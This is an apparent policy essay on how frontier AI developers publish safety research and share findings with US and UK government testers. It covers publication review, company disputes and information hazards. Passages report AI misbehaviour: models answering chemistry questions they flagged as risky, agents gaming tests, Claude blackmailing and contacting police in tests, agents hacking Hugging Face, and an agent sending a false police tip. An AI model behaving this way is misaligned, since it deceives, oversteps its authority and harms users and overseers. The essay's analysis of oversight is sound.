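# Publishing AI safety research and sharing it with government: how it is done and what oversight gains

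## What safety research is, who sees it, and why oversight depends on it

Safety research on frontier AI is the study of what harm a model could do, how it behaves, and whether safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do much of this research on their own systems. Oversight means that people outside a company can learn what it knows about risk, check that information, and act on it. Because companies run the tests and keep the records, oversight depends heavily on what they publish and what they share with governments.

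### One finding, and who hears about it

In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the US government's AI testing centre. The questions are realistic and "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone make a useful substance or a harmful one. Existing tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale put the questions to roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models generally got about half of the dual-use questions right, and the best got about 67%.

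The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings, and even when a model flagged a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such relationship.

It is hard to tell from these scores how much danger there is. Scale wanted to learn about "uplift", the help a model adds to what a person already knows. Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for uplift, because a correct answer that any textbook also contains adds very little. Still, if a model repeatedly flags questions as risky and then answers them, an overseer would want to know before the model reaches millions of people.

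Scale is an outside party and chose to announce its result. Suppose instead that a developer's own staff find the same pattern in a model the company plans to release next month. The research team knows first and knows most, including the exact questions, the full answers and the runs that went wrong. Company leadership probably gets a summary, and it can hold the model back, add safeguards (measures such as refusal training and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help), or release the model anyway. Anthropic's leadership faced a similar decision over Mythos, a model with an extreme ability to find critical software vulnerabilities. According to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but gave it to a group of American companies.

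Four audiences outside the company may also learn of the finding. External reviewers, who are outside people or organisations given non-public access to check a developer's claims, hear of it if the company grants them that access. Other developers have a practical interest because their models may well have the same weakness; the DualChem result, for example, was a pattern across many models. Government testers may learn of the finding under voluntary agreements and may pass on what they learn. When the UK government told Parliament about its institute's plans, it promised to share what it learned with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The public usually learns last, often from a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards.

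The further people are from the research, the less detail they tend to see. The team has transcripts, a reviewer might get some of them, and a newspaper reader sees a result reported as a percentage.

### Four kinds of safety research

The DualChem scores combine two sorts of evidence that are easy to confuse. How many questions a model gets right is a matter of capability. Whether it answers a question that it has just flagged as risky is a matter of behaviour. Safety research as a whole falls into four kinds:

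- capability tests, which measure what a model can do, above all in dangerous fields
- studies of model behaviour, which look at what a model tends to do and under what conditions
- methods for making models safer, such as new training techniques, filters and monitoring
- incident analyses, which reconstruct how a real failure happened

Government testers have put much of their effort into capability tests. The UK's institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A capability result is fairly easy to state and compare, but also easy to misread. If a model scores badly because it refused half the questions, the score reflects its safeguards, and someone who gets round them will find the model more capable than its score suggested.

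Behaviour is harder to measure, particularly in agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether the final booking was right. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, which only the full record of its steps would reveal. The US centre has written a research post on a related problem, cheating on tests. If a model finds a shortcut to a high score, the score is useless as a measure of capability, though the shortcut is evidence of how the model behaves.

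Work on safety methods comes from governments as well as companies. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced funding for 60 projects in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. When a new method is published, an overseer still needs to know whether the developer uses it and whether it works on the model in question, which takes a further test.

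Incident analyses start from something that has already gone wrong. The Associated Press describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police could see the tip, but to learn why the agent sent it, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, the steps it took and the information it had at each step. Whoever built or ran the agent would hold most of that.

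### Why outsiders cannot simply redo the work

In most sciences a doubtful reader can repeat the experiment, and this is sometimes possible in AI safety research too. Scale tested about 30 models it had not developed, and anyone with enough hardware can study an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to download. The US centre did so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST. Experiments on closed models are harder to repeat, and hardest before release, when the stakes are highest.

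Even with ample expertise and computing power, a state cannot test a model that a company has not yet shown to anyone outside it. New York State launched its own testing programme in 2026 at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly.

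Outsiders also don't normally have access to a version of the model without safeguards. If an outside chemist asks a public chatbot a dangerous question and it refuses, the chemist learns only that the filter worked once. The developer's team can switch the filter off and test what dangerous information the model can provide.

A third obstacle is that outsiders lack access to the company's internal logs. The company can use these logs to count how often a model misbehaved during months of internal use and to trace a single failure back step by step. An outsider who sees one strange answer cannot tell whether the model has given others like it.

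Testing also takes computing power and the money to pay for it, because testing an agent properly can mean running long tasks many times. The US centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even a well-funded tester needs the company's cooperation. The UK institute lists "priority access to top models" alongside its funding and computing resources when it describes what its staff have to work with.

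Developers also depend on government. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argues that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A developer's biologists may not know which detail would matter most to a weapons programme. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, US congressman Josh Gottheimer similarly says that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A good test of the worst risks therefore needs both the company's model and some of the knowledge that government holds.

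### May it publish, will it, and can anyone check?

Arguments about openness in AI often run together three questions that have different answers and call for different remedies.

A company may not be free to publish its test results. A contract can forbid it, as can secrecy rules if a test relied on classified knowledge. Publishing a detailed result might also help someone do harm. Government testers face limits too. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the US centre to stop publishing on leading models.

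Another is whether the company will choose to publish what it is free to publish. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, though not with the public, and that President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office. New York's RAISE Act goes further by requiring large developers, from January 1, 2027, to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

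Publishing more does not necessarily let anyone check what the company says. A long system card can leave its readers unable to confirm any of its numbers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, asks for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

Giving readers what they need to check a result can also weaken the test, as DualChem illustrates. Scale published the headline results but withholds the questions, for the good reason that developers' models learn from widely available tests, and a model that has already seen the questions will score too high. The US measurement agency NIST took a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform unveiled in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the questions secret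 protects the test but prevents readers from rerunning it, so someone else has to check the results.

It matters a lot who an evaluator answers to. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. In December 2026 the White House announced milestones for a voluntary accord with six companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. An auditor working inside a company can check far more than the public can, but the milestones listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include no duty to publish what the auditor finds.

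### NIST and its AI centre

In the United States, the job of testing frontier models for the government has fallen mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement science, standards and technology. NIST's *General Information* describes the agency as "non-regulatory", and IEEE's profile, *NIST*, explains that it does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. NIST can measure a model and write guidelines, but it has no general power to make a company hand over a model or withhold one from release.

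The Department of Commerce's AI centre has had three names in three years. The department announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) gave the institute the task of leading government work on "AI safety and trust", especially the evaluation of the most advanced models. Working with partners from universities, civil society and industry, the institute was also to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

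On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

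FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said at the time that the centre's primary role looked more or less the same. That seems right about the daily work, since the centre kept testing models and writing guidelines. But the description of whom the work is for changed. The stated mission no longer mentions universities and civil society, and none of the six tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce listed is to tell the public what the evaluations find.

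By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name matches an order by President Trump that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes humans at every mental task, so the new name poorly describes what the centre tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

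The centre's place in government has been less stable than its mission. One director served for a few days in April 2026 and another for a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still also acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials so close to the president could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

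### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became an institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. Its *About* page describes it as a research organisation inside government. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it measures those risks and develops and tests ways to reduce them.

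It too has changed its name. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new word better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse then. Other governments have treated it as a model. One of its leaders visited Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year.

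### What an overseer does with a finding

The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, and uses it to inform the public and set national standards. In AI, different bodies do different parts of this work, and nobody is firmly responsible for some parts.

An overseer can use findings to set rules, which takes evidence about a whole class of models more than about any one of them. It can also warn users, but only if it is allowed to speak publicly. It can compare developers too, but the companies' own research is a weak basis for this. The British government observed in the institute's founding document that developers' safety research has no common standard of quality or consistency. Two companies may both report that a model is "low risk" after tests of very different difficulty. A shared test such as DualChem makes their results easier to compare.

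Asking a developer for changes requires less publicity. A tester who finds a way around a filter can tell the company privately, and the company can fix the flaw before anyone else finds out. The public may never hear about it and may be no worse off. But a private request works only as long as the developer wants to cooperate, and outsiders cannot see whether the developer made the changes.

A safety finding can delay a release only if it arrives early enough and someone has the power to block the release. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary government access to certain models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would make the review compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer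 would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so users might already have it when reviewers discovered a danger on day 61.

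## How companies decide which safety findings to publish

People inside an AI company decide whether to release a safety finding to the government or the public. A research team can rarely publish on its own authority. It writes a draft, which managers, lawyers and others then approve, cut, delay or refuse. Outsiders know about this review mainly from former employees, reporters with anonymous sources and occasional remarks by the companies. These accounts are incomplete, and they cover OpenAI and Google DeepMind in much more detail than Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

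### From draft to release

Suppose again that a developer's staff find that an unreleased model recognises risky chemistry questions and answers them anyway. Someone first has to decide whether to write up the finding. An internal memo with three charts may be enough for a release decision, but a paper needs cleaner experiments, comparisons with earlier work and weeks of someone's time. A lot of research probably stops here without anyone blocking it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. He doesn't say how much of that work was blocked and how much was never written up.

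If there is a draft, a manager checks that the result holds up and that the team can spare the time. Google DeepMind apparently has a rule that researchers must get multiple approvals before they publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report.

The public accounts don't name every reviewer or say in what order they see a draft, but any large technology company would run legal, security, communications and product checks. Lawyers look for anything that might breach a contract, expose users' private data or become evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that a company's detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour, which are liabilities no firm wants to advertise. Lawyers may therefore cut the passage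 that an overseer would most like to read.

Security staff look for details that would help an attacker and for trade secrets. The most closely guarded secret at the moment is a model's architecture, its internal design. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes a deal that gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories including architectures, because of the risk of leaks. The rule covers conversations with reviewers, not papers, but a company that withholds its architecture from reviewers with this much access is unlikely to publish it.

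Communications staff consider how a finding will look in a headline. Product staff consider whether it reveals an upcoming feature or makes the product look worse than a rival's. Most complaints about publication review are about these two checks, which have little to do with whether the finding is true.

The best first-hand account of such a review is from Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024. In his post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says that he helped write several versions of the company's publication policies and that some limits are reasonable in industry. But OpenAI's output was reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. His claim that review limited what he could publish is fairly credible because he wasn't bitter toward OpenAI and recommends working there in the same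 post. He doesn't say which reviewers made publishing difficult.

After the review, the company may publish the paper, often with cuts, or refuse to publish it. It may also impose an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing the research and publishing it. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, Google DeepMind's management held some papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely. A six-month delay is a nuisance for a paper on a general training method, but it may cover most of the period in which a finding about a model already in use matters, since developers now replace their models several times a year.

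### Where the companies publish, and who checks it first

Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. When Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, they found no Anthropic papers and had to collect them from the company's site. Anthropic researchers have said informally that they have wide freedom to publish, and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, so they are weak evidence.

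OpenAI also relies heavily on its own channels. In October 2026 the company's research leaders defended their record on "monitorability", which means keeping a model's written reasoning clear enough for people to check. They cited published research, a set of tests that OpenAI had released openly, a system card, a post on X and blog posts, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Blog posts can be excellent and can appear within days, but independent referees don't review them first.

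Google DeepMind comes closest to publishing like a university department. Its publication list has a column for the conference or journal where a paper appeared, so readers can see which papers were peer reviewed. Its product safety documents have followed academic practice less closely. At a 2024 summit, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Earlier that year, OpenAI was also weeks late with the system card for Deep Research, its research agent.

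Meta has long published through FAIR, its fundamental AI research lab, which released widely used open-source software such as PyTorch. xAI's approach is the hardest to assess because Strauss and colleagues did not include the company in their sample, and there seems to be no public account of how it reviews research.

The available counts don't show what share of each company's safety research has passed peer review. Strauss and colleagues count research blog posts alongside papers, and AI researchers commonly post papers on arXiv, a public server, without waiting for referees. Peer review would also be a weaker check than in other sciences, because referees are outside the company and usually can't rerun an experiment on a closed model.

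### What a count of papers can show

The best quantitative evidence on corporate publishing is a dataset by Strauss and colleagues. They started with 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (795 academic and 383 corporate) and sorted them into eight topics.

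Computer science papers can have dozens of authors, so for most of the analysis the researchers divided each paper among the institutions behind it. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. The totals for all generative AI research, safety included, look like this:

| Institution | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Average citations per paper |
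|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

The companies wrote less than half as many papers as the universities, but their papers were cited about 120,000 times, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Citations measure attention rather than quality, but other researchers clearly build on this work, so a paper that one of these companies withholds is probably a bigger loss than the number of papers suggests.

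Strauss and colleagues also found that corporate safety research was mostly about alignment and testing before release. Keyword searches for high-risk real-world uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, matched only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. They found 6 corporate papers and 16 academic ones on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or attachment to chatbots.

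The 4% is a rough figure. The researchers searched only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that described the same problem in other words. They also left out system cards, where developers report much of their testing, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Still, these errors would have to be very large for the true share to be substantial. The companies also hold nearly all the data about how people use their products.

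The number of papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues say the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, but they also note that DeepMind had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini product. Researchers who work on a product write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing.

Counting published papers can't distinguish between those explanations, because the count excludes unpublished work. Two companies might each publish 20 safety papers in a year, even though one finished 22 projects and the other finished 60, refused to publish 15 drafts and never wrote up the rest. Their paper counts in OpenAlex would be the same. An outsider would need to know how many drafts entered review and what happened to each, and only the company has that information.

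### Disputes at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

The Google DeepMind dispute became public in April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports the Financial Times had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead. Some of the withheld work was directly about safety or quality. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

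The second half of that claim fits better with a company that wanted to avoid public comparisons of any kind than with one that was only hiding its own faults. For an overseer the result is much the same, since the public might also want to know about a weakness in a rival's model. Google DeepMind replied, as relayed by Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies still let its teams publish. That is compatible with nearly everything the scientists said, because they complained of delays and selective refusals, and a company can impose both while hundreds of other papers come out.

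At OpenAI, the dispute was about economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left, according to WIRED's reporting, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Four sources told WIRED, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing bad news, such as job losses, while it promoted findings like the 40 to 60 minutes a day that its products supposedly save a worker.

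OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it puts the technology into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcome. A company should fix the problems it finds in its own product as well as write about them. But requiring a solution before publication would hold back the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and outsiders may need to hear about those soonest.

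Two departures and four unnamed sources are decent evidence of a real disagreement at OpenAI. But the accounts in eWeek and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* don't identify a particular paper that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders can't judge whether a refusal was reasonable. The dispute was also about labour economics research rather than safety research, although the company has the same motives for wanting good news in both.

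Meta's dispute was milder. In autumn 2025, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that FAIR's papers would need an additional review. Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that competitors could use. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, reportedly talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. Meta said, and heise online's *FAIR* repeated, that it had not prevented researchers from publishing. An extra review can still delay publication considerably.

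The most serious dispute so far was over a suspected leak, not a paper. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Before the firings, Balesni had drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

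OpenAI's statement says that Korbak, Wang and Balesni broke clear policies on sensitive information, that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three reply that they acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that OpenAI's remaining staff can't either, since a company that had fired people for criticism would have every incentive to deny it.

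The firings matter for publication even if OpenAI's account of them is entirely correct. Outsiders learn about safety findings from conversations as well as papers, and the conversations often come months earlier. Researchers who don't know which conversations could end their careers will have fewer of them. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors. Such rules would take little effort and would also help the company's security team.

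### Why a company publishes, and why it might not

AI companies publish a lot of safety research and benefit from doing so. It helps them hire, because researchers like to work where they can put their names on papers. It also builds their reputation. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring both Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence. Academics and rivals also test the published methods, find flaws and publish fixes that the companies can use.

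Publishing a result takes staff time, which is probably the most common reason results go unpublished, and the most innocent one. Companies also consider whether a finding would help their rivals, because safety research and product research overlap more than their names suggest. Training from human feedback began partly as a way to make models do what people want, and it became one of the techniques that made chatbots worth paying for. A company with a new method of this kind might reasonably call it safety research and still see a commercial reason not to publish it.

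Makers of autonomous vehicles are also tempted to withhold safety information. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of these firms to find out why companies seldom share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge for their own company rather than as something that belonged to the public, a barrier that earlier research had missed.

Developers have a competitive reason to withhold findings that make an AI product more reliable. If a developer learns how to stop a coding model from cheating on its tests, customers will notice the improvement, and the developer gains by keeping the method to itself. This reason is weaker for findings about catastrophic risks. Passengers care whether their own car will crash, but a business that buys a chatbot bears only a tiny share of the risk that the model helps someone start a pandemic. Buyers won't pay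 much extra to reduce that risk, so the developer gives up little by sharing what it knows. If it withholds such a finding anyway, it is more likely because publishing would be dangerous, expensive or embarrassing than because it wants a competitive edge.

Outsiders can also learn about a car crash on a public road more easily than about a model's misbehavior in an internal test. The crash leaves a wreck and witnesses, while the misbehavior is recorded in a log file that the company owns.

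### Does the press punish candour?

People who work on AI safety often say that a company which reports its own model's bad behaviour gets worse coverage than one which says nothing. The usual example is Anthropic, whose May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. The card also reported that when testers gave the model access to a command line, told it to take initiative and showed it serious wrongdoing by a user, it would frequently lock the user out of systems or email the press and the police. Anthropic called these "concerning extremes". Much of the coverage portrayed Claude as scary, and some readers came away thinking that Anthropic had designed the model to inform on its users.

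The complaint is partly fair. In June 2025 Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found that blackmail was not unique to Claude. Someone who had read only the May headlines would have blamed the one company that had tested for it. But some of the criticism was about the model's behaviour rather than the disclosure, and customers have good reason to care whether a model might email the police. We also can't tell from the coverage whether Anthropic lost any customers or recruits over the episode.

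OpenAI fared worse in 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It let METR carry out a limited inquiry, and according to the Hindustan Times article, METR's report laid the groundwork for the "first great national panic over AI safety". Candour about jobs has also drawn political criticism. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering.

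Failing to publish can bring bad press too. Google's missing model card led to critical articles in April 2025, and in August British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over it, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports. The absence was news because everybody expected a model card. Nobody outside a company expects any particular research paper, and reporters can't write about the absence of a study they have never heard of. So the press penalty for candour seems real, though nobody has measured it well, and it is strongest for voluntary research. Requiring every company to produce the same document makes candid companies stand out less and draws more attention to any company that doesn't publish.

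### Signs of a poor reason

Some findings should stay private for a while because they would help someone do harm. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a finding out of caution or embarrassment. A few signs help, though each has an innocent explanation.

Knowing who else has seen an unpublished finding helps explain why the company withheld it. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep a result from the public, but seldom a reason to keep it from a government tester with security clearance or from the safety team at another developer with the same problem. If a company has shown the result to no one else, its worry is probably about something other than misuse.

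It is also informative whether the results a company publishes tend to favor it. How dangerous a finding is to publish has no particular connection with whether it flatters the company. If good news comes out promptly while bad news waits for more work, somebody is selecting, even if each delay has a plausible reason. The complaint about OpenAI's economists was of this kind, and it's more worrying because Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. This reporting line proves nothing about any single paper, but it does put the research team under someone responsible for the company's image.

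Timing can also reveal why a company delayed a paper. If the aim was to protect users, the company should publish once engineers have fixed the flaw. Competition is the more likely reason when the delay ends just after a product launch, or lasts six months for every paper regardless of subject.

The reasons reviewers give staff for their objections also matter. A reviewer who is worried about a specific passage can point to it, and the author can cut it and resubmit. Vague or shifting objections, or ones that nobody will put in writing, are a bad sign. When good researchers leave and say they want to publish more freely, as Brundage did, that is weak evidence on its own, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Several such departures from one team would be stronger evidence.

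A company could answer these suspicions without revealing any findings. Each year it could publish how many safety drafts entered review, how many it released, delayed or refused, how long the delays lasted, and the broad reason for each refusal. An outside reviewer could check the figures against the company's records.

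## Judging whether a finding is too dangerous to publish

Some safety findings would help someone do harm, and a company is right to withhold them. This danger is usually called an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards into types, and *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them with short definitions. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous that they could already have found.

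When a developer's unreleased model answers chemistry questions that have been flagged as risky, the answers are a data hazard. If the staff also find a kind of request that reliably gets past the filters, that is an idea hazard. A headline about the model's unusual skill at dangerous chemistry may be an attention hazard, because readers learn which model to try. Cutting passages from the paper works well for the answers but poorly for the idea, and it does nothing about the headline.

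### The arguments for and against openness

AI researchers publicly debated whether to release potentially dangerous work in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, and withheld its larger versions for fear that they would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how other researchers responded. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, immediately published his own team's model. He agreed that such models were dangerous, but thought this was a reason to publish them, because researchers need access to the tools to expose misuse and guard against it. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that malicious people could build their own generators and that defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it.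 Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that withholding it was futile.

Openness also helps correct errors. If a team publishes enough detail, an outside reader may notice, for example, that a model scored low on a danger test only because it refused the tasks. Publishing also spreads methods, so once one developer finds a good way to catch a model cheating on tests, every other developer can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of publication on security grounds, but they say that open research lets outsiders see which projects AI labs are working on, and that nobody can hold the labs accountable without this information.

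The argument for restricting publication starts with the help it gives attackers. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and their OpenAI colleagues argued for cautious release in 2019. The strongest reason for caution is that publication is irreversible, whereas a company that withholds a result can still publish it later.

A second worry is that safety research speeds up AI progress in general. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside a model that help it continue patterns. Later that year a group centred at Stanford used tests inspired by that work to design a new type of language model. The interpretability researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this kind of spillover in a 2023 essay and still leaned towards publishing most such work. The worry applies less to test results than to methods, because reading that a model lies under certain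 conditions doesn't teach a rival how to build a better one.

Published tests can also leak into training data and inflate later scores, which is why Scale AI keeps its DualChem questions private. Test writers can add a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a document for exclusion from training, but it works only if developers search for it and remove the documents that contain it.

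Leakage can change how a model behaves as well as how it scores. In 2025 Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mistook details from a fictional scenario for facts about its own situation. The scenario came from experiments on deceptive AI whose transcripts Anthropic researchers had helped to publish. Leakage is a reason only to keep test questions and transcripts off the open web, not to withhold them from outside testers or to keep the scores secret.

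### Who gains more from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication will help attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. For example, a national weapons laboratory may not need the paper, while a teenager may not understand it. Ready-made code lets less skilled people use a finding, while a deep scientific insight mainly helps the very capable.

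Defenders also have to be able to use what they read. Whether a finding is too dangerous to publish depends too on how many people will start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how much spreading that solution costs.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the popular argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision would be best for the whole field to make. That is a good way to write a shared policy, because otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another team would. It is less convincing for a company whose rival has already posted the result, because withholding it then protects nobody.

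Software does well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a weakness in master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. There was no cheap fix, since building owners all over the world would have had to change their locks one at a time. Nuclear technology does worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

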